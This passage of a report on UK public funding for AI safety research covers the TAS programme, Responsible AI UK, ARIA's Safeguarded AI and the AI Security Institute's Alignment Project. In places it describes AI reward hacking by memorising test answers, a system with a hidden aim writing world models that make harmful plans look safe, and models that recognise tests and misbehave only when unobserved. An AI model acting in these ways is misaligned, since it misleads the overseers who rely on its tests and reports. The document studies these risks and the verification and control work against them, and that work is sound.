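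The university groups in Oxford and Cambridge were better placed, though Oxford had frozen the Future of Humanity Institute's fundraising. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk spent about $1.3 million in 2021, and its grants would all run out by mid-2024, so it had a reason to look for more money.

A bidder then had to satisfy UKRI's criteria. In the responsibility call, UKRI ranked fit to the call equally with research quality. UKRI also scored national importance, which could include a contribution to Britain's economic success. Another criterion was plans to involve people who would use the results, but a project on whether a future agent might resist being switched off had no current users.

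Industrial partners also helped keep the two communities apart. Design Informatics' *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Governance and Regulation* lists 18 collaborators, including BAE Systems, Thales, Legal & General, the Civil Aviation Authority, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Most were concerned with aircraft, software or insurance, and none was an alignment group. Private funders did not require such partnerships, and a researcher whose next grant depended on a private funder had little reason to learn what an aviation regulator needed.

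The doctoral centres provide a rough test of this explanation, because they too had industrial partners and had competed for UKRI's money. Their students chose topics after the grant was in place, and several at the STAI centre chose alignment, whereas TAS teams had to match their topic to one of UKRI's headings before they received any money. This suggests that it mattered a good deal when researchers had to commit to a topic. The test is only rough because some of the students who chose alignment were interested in it before they applied.

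The rules and incentives are the best of the four explanations for the shortage of alignment projects in the TAS programme. They do not explain why its researchers cited so little alignment work, since citing a paper requires neither money nor a funder's approval. Differences in method and vocabulary probably explain more of that. The distinction between robots and software explains the least overall.

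### The case that something was lost

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued in *Bridging the gap* (2021) that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about existential risk wanted many of the same policies, and that public disagreement between the two groups reduced the legitimacy of both. Juric and colleagues made a similar point about research. They thought the field's habit of publishing outside peer-reviewed outlets made it harder to share ideas and more likely that people would reinvent them.

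Andrew Critch, an alignment researcher at Berkeley, surveyed established areas of AI research and asked how much "contributing to and/or learning from" each might reduce existential risk. Under that approach, these fields are possible sources of help as well as places to spread concern about alignment.

The TAS side might have gained from alignment research on incomplete specifications. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that an incomplete specification can cause false alarms or lead a program to construct an incorrect system. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied what happens when a machine optimises for only some of the things people care about and those things compete for limited resources.

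Suppose the hospital values the robot's speed, s, and its clearance from drip stands, c, equally, so that the true value of its behaviour is s + c. The two compete, and the robot can only achieve scores for which

s² + c² ≤ 100.

The engineers forget clearance and reward only speed. A mediocre learner might reach s = 8, which leaves room for c = 6 and a true value of 14, while a perfect one reaches s = 10, which forces c to 0 and lowers the true value to 10. Both robots have the same specification, but the one that learned it better is worse for the hospital. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell discuss two remedies, limiting the machine's overall impact and having people keep updating its objective, but both depend on somebody knowing which attributes the objective left out. An engineer who knew this result would have a reason to recheck a specification whenever the learning system improved, even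 if the task had not changed.

Alignment researchers might also have learned from the TAS programme, particularly about monitoring. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) later asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research under the heading "reliability and security", which included alignment. Oversight and monitoring of agents built on language models came fourth, averaging 4.67 out of 5 for importance and 4.22 for tractability. In its first two years, the Verifiability node had worked on a general framework for monitoring autonomous systems. Monitoring a firefighting drone is much simpler than monitoring a language-model agent, but engineers in both cases have to decide what to record, when to intervene and whether there will be time to do so.

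The specialists also rated eight areas as highly important but unlikely to yield much for $10 million over two years. Some concerned the security of AI systems and others the inner workings of models. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years. Public funders are used to running such programmes; TAS nodes, for example, had 42 months of funding. The survey is only a rough guide, because 53 of the 515 people invited took part and each area received about five assessments on average. It also reflects opinion in 2025, when language-model agents were far more capable than anything UKRI could have seen in 2019.

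### The case for a division of labour

Juric and colleagues considered value alignment the most important topic in the long term, because a machine whose goals match people's has no incentive to harm them. They thought other approaches could hardly offer general guarantees if the machine's goals differed from people's and it was more capable than they were. On this view, a proof about a hospital robot's speed is useful to the hospital but gives little protection against a superhuman agent, so a small field would have been unwise to spend its time on such proofs.

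There is also an economic argument for this separation. A company can't sell a driverless car that keeps crashing, so it has to pay for some safety research even without charity or government funding. Few companies in 2019 would have lost a sale because nobody knew how to supervise a superhuman agent. Private donors could therefore achieve more by funding research on supervision, and UKRI could reasonably leave that to them while it focused on the systems that British hospitals and regulators would encounter first.

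Someone can support a division of labour without wanting two separate fields. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divided safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "external safety", which concerns the setting in which people use a system. Under that scheme, most technical TAS research would count as work on robustness or monitoring, and its engineers could specialise without learning to build reward models.

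Specialists still need to know which results from other areas affect their own. The economic argument justifies separate projects and budgets, but it does not explain why an engineer writing about incomplete specifications should miss a paper on what powerful optimisers do with them. There is a stronger case that missing such papers was a loss, although the loss may have been small. Nobody has shown that a TAS robot failed, or that an alignment project went wrong, because its researchers had missed a paper from the other community.

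## From 2023, public money for alignment research itself

After 2022 the government funded safety research by two routes. UKRI renewed its existing programmes, with many of the same people and much the same idea of trust. Two newer public bodies, the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), began funding work on controlling very capable AI systems. In 2025 the institute launched a fund with "alignment" in its name.

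### UKRI's programmes after 2022

In June 2023 ministers announced £54 million for trustworthy and secure AI research, but only about three-fifths of it, £33 million, was for work on that subject. According to the UK government's *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*, £31 million of this went to a consortium led by the University of Southampton and £2 million went to businesses for 42 studies of tools for assessing AI. Of the rest, £13 million went to 13 net zero projects on subjects such as biogas and new woodland, and £8 million paid for two Turing fellowships, whose subjects included drug design and healthcare imaging.

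The consortium became Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), led by Sarvapali Ramchurn, the director of the TAS hub. Its 2023–24 annual report, *Vision to Reality*, gives UKRI's investment as £35 million and lists a leadership team of 16. At least four of them also held posts in the TAS hub or the STAI centre: Ramchurn, Joel Fischer, Kate Devlin and Caitlin Bentley.

UKRI had fixed the TAS nodes' topics in advance, but RAi UK chose its research themes after it was funded. It held more than 20 roundtables with academics, companies, charities and government, and settled on three themes: organisations and economies that use AI responsibly; reducing AI's harms and increasing its benefits; and law and regulation. An alignment project could perhaps have fitted under the second, but alignment was not a theme of its own. The consultation therefore produced much the same priorities as UKRI's officials had chosen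 in 2019. The technology being studied did change, as one of RAi UK's large projects deals with the limitations of language models.

The annual report mostly counts the consortium's activity in its first year: 23 research projects launched, over £17 million committed, and more than 15 panels and presentations. These figures don't measure whether any hospital or bank now uses AI more safely. Most of the research had only just begun, and RAi UK's largest projects started in May 2024.

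UKRI also gave twelve centres £117 million in its second round of doctoral funding, an average of £9.75 million each, up from £6.25 million in the first round. One of them, SAINTS at the University of York, trains students in the safety of AI systems. An opportunities board for effective altruists has since advertised it. This is slight evidence of contact, because it shows only that somebody in the movement thought the training would be useful to the board's readers.

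### The institute's first grants

The AI Security Institute mainly tests advanced AI models for the government, but it also gives grants. Its Systemic AI Safety Grants funded work to protect hospitals, workplaces, financial markets and other things that depend on AI. The institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists 20 projects, each with up to £200,000, so the round cost at most £4 million.

EPSRC and Innovate UK ran the assessment. More than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, which an expert panel then judged. Up to that point the process resembled an ordinary UKRI competition, but the institute, which is part of the government, made the final selection. Its staff therefore had a say that research council officials would not normally have, and their role was closer to that of staff at a private foundation.

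The winning projects resembled TAS research. They studied AI in operating systems, the skills of workers who supervise machines, privacy in smart glasses and similar devices, and accidents in high-hazard industries. A few were closer to the alignment agenda. For example, Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang at Oxford studied "hard choices", in which neither option is better but the two are not equal. A machine that ranks everything by a single score cannot represent such a choice. A separate AI Security Institute scheme, the Challenge Fund, offers £50,000 to £200,000 for work on any of the institute's priorities.

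### How Safeguarded AI joins verification to alignment

ARIA is separate from UKRI and lets its programme directors start and stop work quickly. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024, is the most direct attempt so far to use formal verification against the risks that alignment researchers worry about. The programme's founding director, David "davidad" Dalrymple, wanted powerful AI systems to act in the world only through a "gatekeeper" that would block any plan without a mathematical guarantee.

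In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann describes the parts that such a guarantee needs. The following example, with invented figures, illustrates them. After a shortage, a hospital has 7 boxes of a medicine, needs to get back to 20, and asks an AI system to plan the orders.

- The *world model* describes what can happen. Under the AI's plan, each day the stock rises by one box with probability 2/3 and falls by one with probability 1/3.
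- The *specification* sets out what is acceptable. The chance of running out before the stock reaches 20 must be at most 1 per cent.
- The *certificate* is evidence that the plan meets the specification in that model. Here the AI supplies a score for every stock level s, V(s) = 1/2ˢ.

A *verifier*, a program small enough for people to trust, then checks the certificate:

1. The score is never negative, and it equals 1 when there are no boxes left.
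2. On average, tomorrow's score is no higher than today's. From a stock of s, the average is 2/3 × 1/2ˢ⁺¹ + 1/3 × 1/2ˢ⁻¹, which comes to exactly 1/2ˢ.
3. The score at the start is within the limit. With 7 boxes it is 1/128, or about 0.8 per cent.

Together these checks prove the guarantee. The average score cannot rise, so it is still at most 1/128 when the episode ends. Every case in which the hospital runs out ends with a score of 1, so the total probability of these cases is at most 1/128.

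Mathematicians call a score of this kind a supermartingale. One of the projects ARIA funded, led by Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham, is about using supermartingales as certificates. In a realistic problem nobody could write the score down by hand, so engineers would train a neural network to find one. That might take a great deal of computation, but checking the result would take far less.

The verifier is relevant to alignment because it doesn't depend on the AI's motives. If the system had learned a goal that a shortage would serve, it could propose a plan with a 10 per cent chance of running out. The gatekeeper would reject that plan because no valid certificate for it exists. The hospital could therefore use the system without first finding out its goals.

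Verification could also improve training. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests. If an AI system has to write a program that sorts deliveries by urgency, and developers test the program on 50 lists, the system can earn full marks by memorising the 50 answers, whereas a proof has to cover every possible list. Requiring proofs would reduce this kind of reward hacking, though only for tasks whose goal somebody can state exactly.

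### Objections and open problems

The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If a strike makes deliveries less likely, so that the stock is as likely to fall as to rise, the true chance of running out from 7 boxes is 65 per cent. The proof would still be valid for the model, which assumes there is no strike.

Part of the response in Ammann's programme is to call for models that can represent ignorance. The engineers might claim only that the chance of a rise is at least 0.6, without saying how likely each value is. The certificate then has to hold for every chance from 0.6 up. A score of (2/3)ˢ meets this requirement, but with 7 boxes it gives a limit of 5.9 per cent, which is too high, so the hospital would need to start with 12. The programme also includes plans for monitors that compare events with the model and a backup controller that takes over when the two diverge. These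 measures don't help if the model leaves out something that no one thought to monitor.

A wrong specification causes the same problem here as in the TAS programme. The AI could keep this hospital's shelves full by buying the last boxes from another hospital, and the certificate would still pass. Ammann accepts that, as machines take over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still audit. One possible kind of specification limits the chance of harm compared with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. This could rule out the hoarding if the world model includes the other hospital.

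The programme has also funded work on whose preferences a specification should reflect, a question that DeepMind's 2018 research plan had set aside. For example, a patient and a finance director may want different limits on the chance of a shortage. Ammann proposes that the people affected deliberate over such risks, and that researchers develop formal bargaining methods for combining those people's preferences when they disagree.

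Using AI to write the models and specifications as well as the proofs raises a more awkward problem. A system with a hidden aim might describe the world in a way that makes a harmful plan look safe, and a proof checker would not detect this. Ammann wants AI to help without people having to trust it blindly, but she concedes that how much it can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. She lists as an open question whether the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. Safeguarded AI therefore reduces the need for aligned AI, at least where a good model of the world exists, but does not remove it.

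After publishing the first thesis in February 2024, ARIA received feedback that the theory might not suit real applications, and it brought forward its call for application teams so that their needs could influence the rest of the programme (ARIA, 2024).

### The change of plan

ARIA set aside £18 million for a single non-profit body to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper would need. It cancelled this funding in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and many of the abilities he had planned to fund would probably be developed anyway. He had already thought he was more likely than not to choose no winner.

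The £18 million went to the tools instead. An earlier call for the software and its human interface had offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The planned software is a kind of database for many AI agents working at once, which accepts a claim only if it comes with a proof. When one agent changes part of a model, the database would recheck only what depends on the change. It somewhat resembles the "verified autonomy store" that the TAS Verifiability node had hoped to build, though that store was meant for human developers.

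The applications also changed, from critical settings to cybersecurity. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams, two of them led from Oxford, would work on safety guarantees for AI in critical settings. ARIA let those projects run to their planned end but dropped the larger planned second phase. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists eight new projects worth £22 million in total, on problems such as containing AI agents and protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. The average project's funding, £2.75 million, is nearly as much as a TAS node's.

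An American military programme, HACMS, provided evidence that formal proof can work in this field. It showed that verified components could withstand sustained attack by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard. But the effort of proof rose steeply with the size of the software. ARIA is betting that AI can greatly reduce that effort. It issued the call that led to the new projects in May 2026. A smaller call opened in September, with a first deadline of 31 October. The whole programme ends in 2027.

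The move to cybersecurity was also a retreat from the programme's original purpose. The gatekeeper could reduce the danger from advanced AI only if developers used it, and Dalrymple had hoped to persuade governments and companies to require it. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely. ARIA also says that events have disproved its hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from open release. A proof about a firewall does not restrain a model that anyone can use, but it may limit the damage when someone uses that model to attack a water company, and ARIA now justifies the work on this basis. The programme has moved closer to TAS in its methods and in its aim of protecting particular systems.

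### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. UKRI and ARIA were among the first backers, alongside Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and a Canadian government institute. UKRI, which had not mentioned alignment in its calls for the TAS programme, was now helping to support a fund solely for alignment research.

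According to *Our priority research areas*, the AI Security Institute asks applicants to address either how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, or how to design systems that do not try. For example, a working off switch addresses the first question, and a system that does not try to stop people from using the switch addresses the second.

The AI Security Institute's rules for applicants were broader than UKRI's. Under its guidance, researchers at universities, non-profit organisations and companies could apply, so an alignment group could lead a project without finding a lecturer at a British university to apply for it. However, the institute paid monthly in arrears, against milestones, which is hard for a small organisation without reserves.

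More than 800 applications came from 42 countries. The AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 and helped each of those applicants improve their research plan and their argument for how it would reduce risk. Expert reviewers and a board then assessed the full proposals. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* confirms 60 awards and a total fund of £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per award, within a range of £50,000 to £1 million.

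The £27 million is only partly British public money. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published in February 2026, attributes £5.6 million of it, about a fifth, to OpenAI. It gives no figure for UKRI or ARIA, so the amount that came from research budgets is unknown. OpenAI has an interest in the results because the research is about controlling the kind of product it makes, although the institute's reviewers and board assessed the proposals.

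Three projects that the institute chose as examples show how far the subject extends beyond the original alignment agenda:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing "Scientist AI". One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The developers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of a hidden agenda.
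- The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT apply the theory of incentives to AI. They are interested in memory, because a designer can make a machine forget something, which no employer can do with a worker.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford study a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. With the usual methods it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach.

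The Stanford project is relevant to the case of the robot that learned to go to blue doors instead of to wards. A developer who knew the odds of each outcome might be able to change them. Silverstein and Ganguli have not yet tested whether their method gives developers this control over large models.

Another grant will pay five researchers to work full-time for two years on whether models can tell when they are being tested, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety*. Suppose a model recognises four out of five tests and never misbehaves on those, but misbehaves on 10 per cent of other tasks. Testers would then see misbehaviour in only 2 per cent of tests, and would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing none in 100 tests. If the model could not recognise tests, that chance would be about 0.003 per cent.

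The government promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but it did not take place as planned. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* states that applications are closed and that the institute is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants.

The main programmes since 2023 compare as follows:

| Programme | Money | Main purpose |
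|---|---|---|
| Doctoral centres, second round | £117 million | PhD training across AI |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Mathematical guarantees, now mainly for cybersecurity |
| Responsible AI UK | £35 million | Responsible development and use of AI |
| Alignment Project | £27 million, partly private | Alignment |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Up to £4 million | Protecting services and institutions that rely on AI |

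The Alignment Project is somewhat smaller than the TAS programme was, even counting private contributions. Adding all of Safeguarded AI would bring the total for alignment to £86 million, but £22 million of that is for cybersecurity projects, many of which would be worth doing even if alignment were already solved.

### Who crossed over

The grant lists contain few people from the programmes of 2018–2022. The 20 systemic safety projects name 48 leaders, and the 22 theory projects in Safeguarded AI name 25. Of those 73, at least three had a clear connection with the earlier programmes:

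| Researcher | Earlier connection | New project |
|---|---|---|
| Philip Torr, Oxford | Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellow | Safety of AI agents that operate computers |
| Caitlin Bentley, King's College London | Co-director of the STAI centre | Training workers to use AI safely in machines |
| Radu Calinescu, York | Research supported by the TAS Resilience node | Modelling and verifying systems that behave unpredictably |

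The count of three is a minimum, because many more academics worked on TAS projects than appear in the programme's best-known papers, and a full list would probably add names. The count also covers only grant-holders, not the institute's own staff of more than 100 technical specialists, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Torr's move is the most interesting of the three because he goes from networks that classify pictures to agents that can use any program on a computer. Nobody can list the conditions in which such agents will operate, yet his project has "certification" in its title. Bentley's subject is close to her earlier work.

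Four of RAi UK's 16 leaders, Bentley, Gina Neff, Jack Stilgoe and Shoaib Ehsan, hold systemic safety grants from the institute, on three projects. The institute therefore drew on UKRI's existing research community, but all three projects deal with work or privacy, so they are not evidence that this community had turned to alignment.

The theory projects provide a better example of the two communities in one programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list includes Calinescu and, two entries later, Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who looks for mathematical foundations for safe learning. ARIA asked both to contribute to a common language for models, specifications and proofs. Kosoy's is one of seven projects that ARIA now marks as closed, while Calinescu's is among the 15 still active. (Another active project, Oxford's SAINT, is separate from York's doctoral centre SAINTS.)

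Crossover from the earlier programmes looks less likely for the Alignment Project, because it recruited worldwide while the earlier programmes recruited mainly in Britain. The three example projects are all North American, and the Tübingen team works in Germany. Another grant went to Alex Smolin in Toulouse and Piotr Dworczak at Northwestern University near Chicago, according to the Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026). Five projects out of 60 are too few to settle the matter.

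The project's advisory board differs from those of the earlier programmes. Its seven members include Bengio, Buck Shlegeris of the alignment group Redwood Research and Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind. None of the seven held a Turing AI Fellowship or a leading post in TAS. Two other members, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, told the AI Security Institute that alignment needs provable guarantees, a view that a verification researcher from the TAS programme would probably have shared.
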